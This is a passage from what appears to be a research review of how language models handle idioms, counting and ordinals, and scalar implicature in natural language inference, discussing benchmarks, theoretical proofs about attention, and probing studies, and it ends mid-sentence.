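FLUTE, by Chakrabarty, Saakyan and colleagues (2022), reverses the order, with a literal premise and a figurative hypothesis. The researchers gave GPT-3 an idiom and its meaning, and it generated one literal sentence that agreed with the idiom and one that conflicted with it. Three experts checked all the sentences and edited 23% of them. The resulting set has 1,000 entailments, 1,000 contradictions and no neutral label, so random guessing is right about half the time.

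In one example, the hypothesis is that Lady Southridge is wringing her hands, "trying to grasp at straws". She is trying desperately to salvage a bleak situation in the entailing premise and "doing absolutely nothing to overturn" it in the contradicting one.

The test set has 250 pairs on 69 idioms, none of which appear in the training pairs. The baseline, a T5 language model with three billion parameters, labelled 79.2% of the pairs correctly. In *Sign of the Times*, Phelps, Pickard and colleagues (2024) calculated a label-averaged F1 (macro-F1) of 0.952 for a later system trained on SNLI with written explanations, then on IMPLI, and finally on FLUTE. GPT-4 scored 0.936 with only an instruction, a difference of about four answers on 250 pairs.

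These scores are much higher than RoBERTa's on IMPLI, but FLUTE is an easier test in some ways. Its idioms are always figurative, so a model never has to reject the figurative reading. Each pair of premises shares one hypothesis, so the hypothesis can't reveal the label, but the premise might, since GPT-3 could often produce phrases like "absolutely nothing" when asked for a contradiction. Phelps and colleagues also note that FLUTE is public, so language models may have seen it in training.

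### Knowing, detecting and inferring

To label an idiom pair correctly, a model may need to:

- **know** what the idiom means
- **detect** whether the writer is using it figuratively
- **infer** whether the hypothesis follows from that meaning

FLUTE tests knowledge of idioms and inference together, and IMPLI also tests detection of idiomatic use by including literal contexts. When a model gets a single pair wrong, neither dataset shows which skill failed. Separate tests of detection can help, and *IdiomX A Multilingual Benchmark for Idiom Understanding, Retrieval, and Interpretation* (2026) treats detection and interpretation as different tasks.

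MAGPIE has 56,622 labelled examples, about 70% of them figurative. The competition task SemEval 2022 Task 2a uses two-word expressions such as "eager beaver" and "insurance company" in English, Portuguese and Galician. On these two detection tests, GPT-4's macro-F1 was 0.896 for MAGPIE but only 0.636 for SemEval, well below its 0.936 on FLUTE. The best fine-tuned systems reached 0.955 on MAGPIE and 0.890 on SemEval. GPT-4's low SemEval score may be partly due to the Portuguese and Galician examples.

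A model can score well at detecting idioms without considering the context. According to Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2024), in *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity*, most literal uses in MAGPIE change the form of the idiom, as in "He kicked the tin bucket angrily", so a model can rely on the change alone. Their own test, DICE, uses the same form for both readings. It has 402 idioms in 2,066 sentences, half literal and half figurative. For example, "against the grain" describes sanding wood in one sentence and a reluctant decision in another. GPT-4 wrote the literal sentences, and linguistics experts removed any that could still be read figuratively.

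Llama 3.1 405B classified 88% of the sentences correctly, and GPT-4o 84%. Llama classified every sentence correctly, literal and figurative, for 60% of the idioms, and GPT-4o did so for 49%. Mi and colleagues took these scores as a sign that models don't use context reliably.

However, much of that drop is expected, because DICE has about five sentences per idiom and a model must get all of them right. If errors were spread at random, Llama, with a 12% error rate per sentence, would get all five right for 0.88⁵, or about 53%, of idioms. GPT-4o, with a 16% error rate, would do so for about 42%. Both models did somewhat better than that, so their errors cluster on particular idioms. The lower scores are consistent with the per-sentence error rates and don't reveal an additional failure.

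The bias towards the figurative reading is clearer, but mainly in older models. Llama 2 70B correctly classified every figurative sentence for 93% of idioms, but every literal sentence for only 25%. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B did about equally well on both. Adding one solved example to the prompt raised GPT-4o's stricter score from 49% to 64%, so some of its errors came from the wording of the task.

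*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) studies how the two readings compete inside a model. It compares the words that models predict after 245 idioms whose literal meanings people had rated as plausible. After "kick the bucket", for example, words like "old" and "sick" fit the figurative reading, while "angry" and "mad" fit the literal one.

### Memorised meanings and meanings worked out from context

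People can often understand an unfamiliar idiom. Chakrabarty, Choi and Shwartz (2021) name two strategies in *It's not Rocket Science*, inferring the meaning from the context and relying on the literal meanings of the words. They asked models to choose a plausible continuation for a story containing an idiom, and models without extra help did much worse than people.

In *Memorization or Reasoning?*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of memorisation. They collected 64,660 idioms in six languages and asked models to choose each one's meaning from five options. A model got an idiom right only if it chose the correct meaning in all three orderings of the options. GPT-4o scored 91% in English and 73% in Korean.

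The researchers then removed the last word of each idiom and counted the idiom as memorised if the model could supply the missing word, such as "lining" in "every cloud has a silver lining". In English, GPT-4o chose the right meaning for 96.4% of memorised idioms and 90.4% of the others. The gap was larger in Chinese (93% against 80%) and for the smaller model Qwen2.5-32B in English (93% against 78%).

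Memorisation clearly helps, but GPT-4o's 90% on the other idioms doesn't show that it worked out their meanings, because a model can know what an idiom means without recalling its exact wording. Models also did better on idioms whose meanings they rated as easier to guess from the words. This is only suggestive, since a model might rate an idiom as easy to guess because it already knows the meaning. Example sentences improved the scores of every model tested, which is better evidence that models use context.

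Fine-tuned detectors depend heavily on having seen the particular expression in training. On SemEval, the same baseline model scored 0.865 when its training data included other sentences with the test expressions, and 0.654 when it didn't. Matheny, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Span Modeling for Idiomaticity and Figurative Language Detection with Span Contrastive Loss*, list the best results on MAGPIE for marking exactly which words form an idiom. The best system is right on 93% of sentences when training and test sentences are split at random, but the best result is 70% when the test idioms are new to the detector. Different systems achieved these two results, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much accuracy drops on unseen idioms.

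"New" here means absent from the fine-tuning data. All these idioms, including FLUTE's 69 held-out ones, are established expressions that may have appeared in a model's pretraining data. Newly coined expressions are a stricter test. Mi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Coil and Shwartz in which GPT-3 explained common noun compounds well but did much worse on novel ones. However, GPT-3 dates from 2020, and the study tested noun compounds rather than idioms.

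Giving a model an idiom's definition is another way to separate not knowing the meaning from not detecting when the idiom is used figuratively. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tests whether models can tell figurative from literal uses of over 100 idioms in each of 18 languages, with and without the definition. If a model fails only without the definition, it probably didn't know the meaning, but if it fails even with the definition, it more likely can't tell from the context which reading the writer intended.

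## Counting and ordinals in tests, proofs and measurements inside models

A person who reads that Mark Leiter and Jonathan Spector founded the Demand Institute accepts at once that two men founded it. To reach the same label by inference, a program has to get through several steps:

1. Find the people who belong in the count. The passage may also name a chairman or a funder, neither of whom founded anything.
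2. Merge repeated mentions. If "Leiter" or "he" appears later in the passage, it adds nobody new.
3. Check that each person fits the description. The hypothesis is about men, so the first names matter.
4. Count the people who remain.
5. Match the result to the number word, which might be "two", "2", "a pair" or "both".
6. Assume that the passage names every founder, which is an instance of exhaustification.

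A mistake at any step can lead to the wrong label. If a model got each step right 90% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would get all six right for 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of pairs. A low score on counting pairs is therefore weak evidence that a model can't count, since only the fourth step is counting in the narrow sense.

Numbers in the premise can make the task harder. *EQUATE* (Ravichander, Naik and colleagues, 2019) discusses a news pair in which police charge "Emmanuel Miller, 16, and Zachary Watson, 17" as adults, and the hypothesis is "Two teen suspects charged as adults". The reader has to recognize 16 and 17 as ages, infer that both suspects are teenagers, and then count them. A program that compared 16 or 17 with "two" would wrongly find a contradiction. It could make the opposite mistake with "Two people were injured in the attack" and "Two people perpetrated the attack",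 where the numbers match but the people are different.

### Stated numbers in EQUATE

EQUATE consists of five NLI tests that involve quantities. Three use real text: pairs from the older entailment competitions (RTE-Quant), sentences from CNN articles (NewsNLI) and headlines from an economics forum on Reddit (RedditNLI). The fourth is the numerical stress test of Naik and colleagues, in which a premise about 100 men building a highway might be paired with a hypothesis about "less than 700 men" building it. The fifth, AwpNLI, turns arithmetic word problems into premise-hypothesis pairs. For example, if Gary had 73 dollars and spent 55 on a pet snake, the hypothesis that he has 18 dollars left is an entailment, and the same sentence with a wrong amount is a contradiction.

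Ravichander and colleagues tested nine models trained on MultiNLI, two of which were transformers from 2018, BERT and the first GPT. For comparison, they wrote a program called Q-REAS, which extracts the quantities from the premise and hypothesis and searches for an equation that yields the hypothesis's number from the premise's. The table gives the accuracy of BERT, GPT and Q-REAS, and of always choosing the most common label.

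| Test | Pairs | Commonest label | GPT | BERT | Q-REAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE-Quant | 166 | 57.8% | 68.1% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
| NewsNLI | 968 | 50.7% | 72.2% | 72.8% | 61.1% |
| RedditNLI | 250 | 58.4% | 52.4% | 49.6% | 50.8% |
| Stress test | 7,500 | 33.3% | 36.4% | 36.9% | 63.3% |
| AwpNLI | 722 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 42.2% | 71.5% |

The transformers did well on news, where much depends on the wording, but no better than guessing on the arithmetic problems. They beat guessing by three points on the stress test, but this means little because Zhou and colleagues later found that retraining the same model can change its score on that test by several points. Averaged over all five tests, the nine models did slightly worse than always choosing the most common label.

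To test whether GPT used the numbers in the news pairs, Ravichander and colleagues took entailed pairs with a quantity in both sentences and changed the quantity in the hypothesis. In one pair, a crash killed 79 people in the premise but "took the lives of 80 people" in the changed hypothesis, so the gold label became contradiction. GPT's accuracy fell from 72.04% on the original pairs to 51.18% on the 218 changed pairs, while Q-REAS's rose from 75.36% to 98.1%. The researchers concluded that GPT relied on the words and not the numbers.

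GPT's mistakes only partly support that conclusion. On the changed pairs, 42.7% of its errors were "neutral" answers. The label "contradiction" is correct only if "79 fatalities" means exactly 79 and both sentences describe the same crash, as Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge. A reader who assumed neither would also answer neutral. Counting those answers as correct would bring GPT's score back to about 72%. GPT clearly ignored the number in the remaining 28% of pairs, where it still answered entailment.

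EQUATE is better evidence about stated numbers than about counting. The highway and pet snake pairs require a comparison or a subtraction. The few pairs that require counting, like the one about the teenagers, are not scored separately, and neither are the news pairs with ordinals.

### What attention can add up

One theoretical explanation for counting errors is based on how attention works. An attention head uses a formula called softmax to give the items in its input weights that sum to one, and it outputs the weighted average of what the items contribute. Suppose a list has *n* items, *k* of which are men, and each man contributes 1 while every other item contributes 0. With equal weights, the output is *k*/*n*. Replacing one of the other items with a man raises the output by 1/*n*, which is 0.2 in a list of five but 0.001 in a list of a thousand. The rest of the network therefore has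 to read the output more precisely for longer lists to tell one count from the next.

An average also loses the total number of items, so two men among five items and four men among ten both give 0.4. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* that a layer without position information gives the same output for a sequence and for that sequence written twice, although every count has doubled. Real models have position information, and a model that can work out the number of items can multiply the average by it to get the count.

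Yehudai and colleagues analyse a simple task in which the network must output how many times the last word of a sequence occurs in it. Their results depend on the vocabulary size, *m*, and the dimension, *d*, which is how many numbers represent each word. They describe two ways to do the task.

The first is a histogram. Each word gets its own dimension, with a 1 there and 0 everywhere else, so the average over the sequence lists the share of every word. The feed-forward part of the layer, which processes each position separately, then picks out the share it needs. This works perfectly if *d* is at least *m*. With fewer dimensions, words have to share them and their counts interfere. Once *m* is at least 2*d*, some inputs produce an error that grows at least as fast as √*n*. Language models are far beyond that point. Qwen3-8B, for example, has about 152,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions.

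In the second method, the last word attends only to copies of itself. Each of the *c* copies gets a weight of 1/*c*, which the feed-forward part has to turn back into *c*. That is easy for small counts, because 1/2 and 1/3 are 0.17 apart, but 1/100 and 1/101 are only 0.0001 apart. Yehudai and colleagues prove that the width of the feed-forward part must grow in proportion to the sequence length.

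They also prove a limit that doesn't depend on the method. Consider two sequences that end in the same word. In one, *N* copies of that word come before it, and in the other, *N* copies of a different word, so the correct answers differ by *N*. If *m* words have to fit into *d* dimensions, some two of them must have similar representations, and a network with moderate weights will give similar outputs for the two sequences. It must then be wrong by almost *N*/2 on at least one of them:

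error ≥ *N*/2 − *KR* / (*m*^(1/*d*) − 1)

*K* is the most the output can change per unit of change in the input, and *R* is the length of the longest word representation. For a fixed *d*, a larger vocabulary shrinks the subtracted term and so strengthens the limit. With Qwen3-8B's numbers, however, *m*^(1/*d*) − 1 is about 0.003, and the subtracted term is about 343*KR*. Even if *KR* were as low as 1, the formula would guarantee an error only once *N* reached nearly 700.

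Another of their proofs is relevant to merging repeated mentions. It shows that a single attention layer can find the count of the most frequent word only if its total capacity grows with the length of the sequence or the size of the vocabulary, whichever is smaller. Finding that count requires at least detecting whether any word occurs twice. The proof doesn't extend to deeper networks, where earlier layers can do part of the computation.

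Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers on the task. Errors grew steadily as the vocabulary expanded, and extra dimensions delayed the increase but did not prevent it. They also asked four pretrained models with two to four billion parameters for an immediate answer. The errors of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B grew steeply with sequence length. Qwen 2.5 3B and Phi 3.5 Mini, whose pretraining relied more on code, mathematics or synthetic data, made much smaller errors, though these also grew. The researchers call the failure on longer sequences an inherent property of the architecture, but the gap between models of similar size suggests that training matters a great deal within the tested range.

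### The effect of layer normalisation

Transformers also contain layer normalisation, which rescales a position's internal numbers to a standard size. This seems harmful to counting, because the size of those numbers could carry the count. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) identified it as an obstacle. In *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly how much it hinders one attention layer that counts the spaces in a text of at most *L* characters.

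Without normalisation, their network can give this prediction for a text with *a* spaces and *b* letters:

prediction = γ*a* / (*a* + *b* + γ)

The number γ is the weight the head puts on an end marker, relative to its weight on one space. If γ is large, the denominator barely changes as the text grows, and the prediction stays close to *a*. Rounding gives the right count as long as the error stays below one half. The worst error is *L*²/(*L* + γ), so γ has to grow roughly with the square of *L*. A γ of 50 is enough for a text of five characters, but a text of a thousand characters needs a γ of about two million. A larger γ brings the network's internal values for neighbouring counts closer together, so the last step needs larger weights to separate them.

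Shaffy and colleagues calculated how fast the largest weights must grow with *L*, depending on where the normalisation comes and whether it includes a learned scale.

| Normalisation | Growth of the largest weights | Increase if *L* becomes 100 times longer |
|---|---|---|
| After attention, learned scale | *L*^(3/4) | 32 times |
| None | *L* | 100 times |
| Before attention, learned scale | *L* | 100 times |
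| After attention, no learned scale | *L*^(3/2) | 1,000 times |
| Before attention, no learned scale | impossible beyond a certain length | – |

Counting is easier with normalisation after attention, using a learned scale, than with no normalisation. Softmax divides by a total that grows linearly with the count, while normalisation divides by a vector's length, which depends on the square of the count. If the count contributes a tenth as much as the end marker, it increases softmax's divisor by 10% but normalisation's by only 0.5%, so the counts stay more evenly spaced. Counting becomes impossible in only one case, and there the limit grows as e^√*d*. With 4,096 dimensions, that is on the order of 10²⁷ characters, so it has no practical effect.

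These results apply when the network outputs a number that is then rounded. If it instead gives a separate score to each possible count, as a language model does when it chooses the next token, the weights need not grow, but the winning score's lead over the others shrinks as texts get longer.

### Depth, and why short lists are different

A transformer could also count one item at a time. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) considers a network that adds to a running counter in each layer, and concludes that *N* layers allow at most *N* steps, or a fixed multiple of *N*. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) makes the same argument and notes that people also count step by step, except that they recognise one to three items at a glance. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) reports that trained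 transformers with one or two layers struggled to extend their counting to longer inputs. Transformers with four layers succeeded, though different counting tasks needed different position encodings.

The architecture can still represent counts. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves that transformers can express any property defined by polynomial inequalities between counts, such as whether the number of *a*'s times the number of *b*'s exceeds the number of *c*'s. The other proofs are about how large or precise the network must be as the input grows.

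The lists in NLI pairs are usually two to five items long. At that length, neighbouring counts are far apart, and a step-by-step counter needs at most five layers, while RoBERTa-Large has 24. The whole premise is often about a hundred tokens long, and if a head averaged over all of them, its outputs for two men and three men would differ by only 0.01. A head that attends mainly to the founders' names avoids this, and finding those names is the first step of the inference, before counting. The proofs therefore explain why a model might miscount a thousand spaces, but not why it would misjudge "founded by two men".

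Measurements on lists of different lengths show the same thing. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven models how many items were in a bracketed list and told them to return only a number. The table shows their accuracy on lists of common English words, with 20 lists per length, so any single figure could easily be off by 10 or 20 points.

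| Model | 3 items | 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 80% | 95% | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 100% | 100% | 90% | 85% | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 95% | 95% | 80% | 75% | 75% | 20% | 0% |
| Gemma 2-27B | 100% | 100% | 90% | 15% | 75% | 10% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 100% | 100% | 90% | 75% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| OLMo 2-32B | 100% | 55% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
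| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 95% | 85% | 35% | 85% | 50% | 30% | 0% |

The seven models averaged 99% on lists of three items, 91% on four and 84% on five, but 23% on eleven. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better on long lists. Even these models nearly always counted the short lists typical of NLI correctly when the items were in brackets and the prompt asked for the count.

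### Whether tokenisation is to blame

A common explanation for miscounting is tokenisation. Language models read text as tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words, so a list of five unusual names might become twenty tokens. If the model counted tokens instead of items, or lost track of which tokens belong together, lists with more tokens per item should be harder to count.

Ait Hou and colleagues found the reverse. Lists of random strings had about four times as many tokens as lists of common words, yet all seven models did better on the random strings, by 7 to 24 points. The strings are more distinctive, which may have made them easier to tell apart. In another test, the researchers put a two-word item such as "new york" into each list, so that the number of items differed from the number of words. When the number of items was even, Qwen 2.5-32B gave the number of items for 65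 to 78% of lists and the number of words for at most 12.5%. This is encouraging for NLI, where most people in a list have at least two names.

Venkatesh avoided the tokenisation problem in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) by using a list of one word repeated ten times ("apple apple apple…"), with each repetition exactly one token. Three of five models still gave a wrong count. Tokenisation may matter more for counting the letters inside a word.

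### Counts inside the model

A collapse of attention onto a few positions can't explain why some models failed and others succeeded. Identical words might cause such a collapse, and the model would then never take in the rest of the list. But Venkatesh found that attention was spread over the ten words about as evenly in the three models that failed (Llama 3.2 1B and 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B) as in the two that succeeded (Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B).

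Researchers can look for the count inside a model with a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the model's internal numbers to predict some quantity. Three studies from 2026 found the correct count this way in models that answered wrongly. In the smaller Llama model that Venkatesh tested, the probe predicted the count almost perfectly from the first layer onwards. Garcia (2026) got similar results in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* for models with 0.4 to 14 billion parameters. Ait Hou and colleagues found that when their models answered wrongly, a probe gave the right count in 85 to 96% of cases, compared with about 7% for a probe fitted to shuffled answers.

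A successful probe doesn't prove that the model has counted. In lists of common single-token words, a longer list also means a longer prompt, so the probe might be detecting the length of the text. Garcia's evidence is stronger here because his passages vary in length independently of the count. Ait Hou and colleagues also found that a probe fitted to lists of up to ten items in Qwen 2.5-32B predicted about 9.9 for every longer list.

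The three studies differ on why the correct count doesn't reach the answer.

Garcia's explanation is a misalignment at the last step, where the model scores every token in its vocabulary. Each token has its own row of numbers, and its score depends on how closely the direction of the internal state matches that row. Garcia found that as the count increases, the state moves in a direction almost perpendicular to the rows for the digits. The cosine of the angle was at most 0.032, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel, compared with about 0.013 for random directions and about 0.1 for information that the model does express. A larger count therefore hardly changes the scores of "2", "3" or "4". Garcia suggests that this happens because digits in ordinary text mostly belong to dates, ordinals and numbered lists, so training rarely rewards linking digits to counts.

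Garcia then tried two repairs on Qwen3-8B. Retraining only the rows for the nine digits raised accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model could answer only with a digit, but accuracy was 0% when it could write any token. Without that restriction, adding a small adapter (7.67 million extra weights in the attention layers) raised accuracy from 7.2% to 83.1%, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points over five training runs.

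The repair is weaker support for the diagnosis than it seems, because alignment and accuracy evidently don't always go together. Garcia also trained adapters for other parts of the network, once each. One that changed only the feed-forward layers reached 96% accuracy, although the correct digit still ranked around 3,400th when he applied the final scoring step to the last layer. Another, which changed a single component of attention, ranked the correct digit first, but the model's accuracy was only 49.5%.

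The failure also depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. Without any repair, Qwen3-8B scored 88.7% on more natural questions about things such as dogs and books, with counts from one to nine. On single-digit questions from DROP, a reading comprehension test, retraining the output rows raised accuracy only from 20% to 28%.

**Overwriting.** Venkatesh traced the wrong answers to feed-forward blocks late in the network. In the smaller Llama model, the block at layer 14 changes the internal state from one that corresponds to "12" to one that corresponds to "8", whether the list has 8, 9, 10, 12 or 15 words. Removing this block never gave the correct answer for ten words, so it can't be the only cause. In the larger Llama model, separating the words with commas, line breaks or vertical bars restored the correct count. Venkatesh analysed one prompt per condition, so it is unclear how far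 the details generalise.

Ait Hou and colleagues argue that models fail in different ways. Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 2-27B often gave an even number for a list with an odd number of items, OLMo tended to give one of a few mid-range numbers, and Llama nearly always counted too low. Even the same error could have different causes. Partly reversing the output of a late feed-forward block fixed 20 to 25% of the Qwen models' odd-number errors, but only 5.5% of Gemma's. Across all lists, this change corrected 84 of Qwen 2.5-32B's wrong answers but made 182 of its right ones wrong.

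Garcia's and Venkatesh's explanations could therefore both be right, each for the models and prompts it was based on. Neither transfers easily to NLI, because a model that labels a pair has to compare its internal count with the word "two" in the hypothesis, not output a digit. A count that is hard to express as a digit might still be usable for that comparison, which none of the three studies tests.

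Two other findings suggest that the steps before counting matter more than the counting itself. When Ait Hou and colleagues had models write out the items before giving the number, Qwen 2.5-32B, Gemma 2-27B and OLMo 2-32B counted 97 to 100% of lists with 10 to 15 items correctly. When they put the items into a paragraph about a warehouse inventory, Qwen 2.5-32B's accuracy fell to 13% on lists with an even number of items, which it had usually counted correctly in brackets. Models count easily once the items are laid out separately, but in NLI they have to extract the items from prose.

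### What an ordinal requires

To use an ordinal, a reader needs to know what the order contains and what puts one thing before another. "First" alone has several uses:

- **Rank:** "Kim finished first" entails that nobody finished ahead of Kim.
- **Date:** "The shop opened on the first of May" entails nothing about other shops.
- **Precedence:** "Kim was the first woman to run the bank" entails that no woman had run it earlier, but not that any woman has run it since.

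Ordinals also depend on counting. "Her third novel" entails that she has written at least three, and "finished third" normally entails that two people finished ahead. To draw these inferences, a model has to connect "third" with 3, but the spelling of the most common ordinals gives little help.

Wennberg and Henter (2024), in *Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models*, studied how ALBERT represents ordinals. They took the embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each word before the network processes any context, from eight versions of the model, and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which they varied most. The positions of "first" to "tenth" along that direction roughly followed their numerical order. All eight versions had the correct sequence up to "seventh", but the last three words were bunched together and often out of sequence.

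Cardinals showed a similar pattern. Numerals such as "7" and number words such as "seven" formed separate clusters, but values increased in the same direction in both, and larger numbers lay closer together. The researchers compare this to a logarithmic scale and suggest it may reflect how often each number occurs in text. They analysed ordinals separately, so the results don't show whether "second" is near "two".

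It is also unclear how much the crowding affects inference. Later layers could separate "eighth" from "ninth" using embedding dimensions that this method ignores. The largest ALBERT model did slightly better on ANLI's ordinal pairs than on ANLI as a whole.

### Finding the *n*th item and tracking order

Newer tests ask language models to pick items by position. *The Position Curse* (2026) covers four kinds of question, which ask for:

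- the 3rd item from the beginning
- the 2nd item from the end
- the item two positions after a given one
- the item one position before a given one

The test also reverses each question by giving the item and asking for its position. Some of the lists contain 20 letters. The models include Claude 4.7 Opus and GPT-5.4, both much more capable than the encoders tested on ANLI. The main finding is that language models struggle to locate the last few items. A hypothesis about the "second to last" king in a long list could still be hard for models to judge in 2026, although few NLI premises contain a list that long.

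Measurements inside models suggest that they do track order, at least the order in which a text mentions things. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) studies how a model links items that belong together, such as the coffee and the box in "the coffee is in Box Z". It found that a small part of the model's internal state records whether an entity came first, second or third in the text. Changing that part changed which items the model paired, so the model uses this information.

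*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (October 2026) extends this to whole facts. When a question refers to one of several facts in a passage, the model's internal state moves to a location that corresponds to the fact's place in the order of mention, and the passage supplies the content. The locations are the same across passages, and editing the state steers the model's answers in new passages. The locations for later facts are closer together, much like the later ordinals in ALBERT and the larger counts in the proofs.

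Texts often mention things in a different order from the one an ordinal refers to. In "Ben came in ahead of Anna, but Carla beat them both", Ben is mentioned first but finished second, and Carla is mentioned last but finished first. A model that relied on order of mention would wrongly accept "Ben finished first". It would do well on results listed from first to last, so its overall score on ordinals would depend on how often texts list things that way. A minimal pair could reveal this reliance by changing the order of mention but not the result, since the label should stay the same.

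## Scalar implicature in models and in human readers

In the ANLI story about Greg's survey, the model was marked wrong for answering that someone who gives all of the information also gives some of it, which is logically correct. The answer is a mistake only if labels should follow the meaning readers take from the words rather than their strict meaning. Researchers who test implicature disagree on this, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which answers they counted as correct.

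### From "some" to "not all"

The philosopher Paul Grice explained in 1975 how a listener can get from one to the other. Suppose a teacher says, "Some students passed." The listener can reason as follows:

1. The teacher is cooperative, so she gives as much relevant information as she truthfully can.
2. "All students passed" would have been more informative, just as short and just as relevant.
3. She must have had a reason not to say it, and the likeliest reason is that she couldn't say it truthfully.
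4. She marked the exams, so she knows whether all the students passed.
5. Therefore, not all of them passed.

Linguists use the term "alternative" for the statement the teacher could have made but didn't. If she had marked only half the exams, step 4 would fail, and the listener could conclude only that she doesn't know whether all of them passed. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) tests this step by checking whether "some" is more likely to be read as "not all" when the speaker has complete knowledge.

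A teacher who says "Some students passed" implicates that not all did, but she can cancel that implicature by adding, "In fact, all of them did." She can't cancel the entailment that at least one student passed, because "Some students passed; in fact, none did" is a contradiction.

The inference also disappears under negation. "It isn't true that some students passed" means that none passed. If "not all" were part of the meaning of "some", the sentence would mean that either none or all of them passed, which is not how people read it. Grice's reasoning explains this, because negation reverses the direction of entailment. "It isn't true that all students passed" is therefore the weaker statement, and the teacher has already made the stronger one. "Not all students passed" likewise suggests that some did, because the teacher could have said that none did.

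### Separate labels for the two readings

*Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) introduced IMPPRES, a dataset of more than 25,000 sentence pairs built from templates to cover implicature and presupposition. Each implicature pair has one label for the literal reading and another for the pragmatic reading, which includes the implicature. The table shows the six kinds of implicature pair, using the example of the students.

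| Premise | Hypothesis | Literal label | Pragmatic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some passed | Not all passed | neutral | entailment |
| Not all passed | Some passed | neutral | entailment |
| Some passed | All passed | neutral | contradiction |
| All passed | Some passed | entailment | contradiction |
| Not all passed | None passed | neutral | contradiction |
| None passed | Not all passed | entailment | contradiction |

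The two labels always differ, so each answer fits at most one reading. Jeretič and colleagues did the same for "or" and "and", "can" and "have to", numbers, adjectives such as "good" and "excellent", and verbs such as "run" and "sprint". They added control pairs, such as "all" with "none", which are contradictions on either reading.

After fine-tuning on MultiNLI, BERT-Large gave pragmatic answers to 55% of the pairs with "some" and "all", literal answers to 36%, and answers that were neither to 9%. On the other scales, its answers fitted neither reading. It treated "or" and "and" as synonyms, and did the same with "good" and "excellent". Its answers on "can" and "have to" were spread over all three labels. A model that doesn't represent "excellent" as stronger than "good" has no basis for the implicature, so those failures are about word meaning.

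BERT got the control pairs right, but they are weak controls because the answer is always "contradiction". A model that always answered "contradiction" would get all of them right, and would also give the pragmatic answer to four of the six kinds of test pair. BERT didn't always answer "contradiction", since more than a third of its answers were literal and the literal label is never "contradiction". A milder bias towards "contradiction" could still have raised its pragmatic score. Such a bias would fit one of the results, that BERT answered pragmatically more often when "some" was followed by "all" (where the pragmatic answer is "contradiction") than when it was followed by "not all" (where it is "entailment"). Jeretič and colleagues suggest instead that seeing both words of the scale makes the inference easier.

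BERT also gave pragmatic answers more often when "some" was in the premise than when it was in the hypothesis. A person might reasonably do the same, since someone chose the premise's words to inform the reader, while the hypothesis is only a statement to check.

BERT probably did not learn scalar implicature from MultiNLI. Three experts in semantics and pragmatics read 200 of its pairs, and at least two agreed on an implicature in only three pairs, none of which involved a scale like "some" and "all". Jeretič and colleagues therefore suspect that BERT learned it in pretraining, from ordinary text whose writers expect readers to draw such inferences.

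According to *On Emergent Social World Models*, a later collection of pragmatics tests called PUB reuses the IMPPRES implicature pairs and has models judge only whether the hypothesis is true given the premise. Each pair has one correct answer, so a model's score depends on which reading the designers chose.

### How strongly people draw the inference

Some uses of "some" hardly suggest "not all". In a 2015 study, Judith Degen collected 1,362 remarks containing "some" from recorded telephone conversations. At least ten people compared each remark with a version containing "some, but not all" and rated how similar the two were in meaning, from 1 to 7. "Some kids are really having it" averaged 5.9, but "That would take some planning" averaged 1.4. Nobody would say that something takes "all planning", so there is no stronger alternative to rule out. Ratings tended to be higher for "some of the"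 than for plain "some", and higher when the phrase was the subject of the sentence.

Schuster, Chen and Degen (2019), in *Harnessing the linguistic signal to predict scalar inferences*, trained a small network on top of BERT's word representations to predict these ratings. On 408 remarks it had not seen, its predictions correlated at 0.78 with the average ratings. The researchers resampled the ratings to estimate how well people's averages would agree with themselves, and got 0.93. The network had also learned some of the right cues, since it predicted a stronger inference when they changed only "some farmers" to "some of the farmers" in a sentence.

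Giving the network the ten preceding remarks didn't improve its predictions, although people do use that context. When a new group rated the remarks without the conversation, their ratings correlated at only 0.68 with the original ones and clustered near the middle of the scale. The network, also given only the remark, came closer to the original ratings than these people did, but it had the advantage of training on ratings by people who knew the context.

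"Correct" here means close to the average human rating, so a network has to give different answers for different uses of "some" to do well. IMPPRES can't test this because it gives every "some" pair of a given type the same labels. In *Predicting scalar inferences from “or” to “not both” using neural sentence encoders*, Li, Schuster and Degen examined whether the result extends to other words.

### Other pairs of words

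The strength of the inference also varies between pairs of words, which linguists call scalar diversity. People readily infer "not all" from "some", but are much less likely to infer "The coffee is not hot" from "The coffee is warm". A model that always drew the inference would resemble people on "some" and "all" but not on "warm" and "hot". *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) warns that methods for making models more pragmatic could erase this variation if they push every pair in the same direction.

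Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 60 pairs of words, with 100 sentences for each. The models were three sizes of Flan-T5 and three sizes of Qwen2, the largest with seven billion parameters. Cho measured their preferences in two ways:

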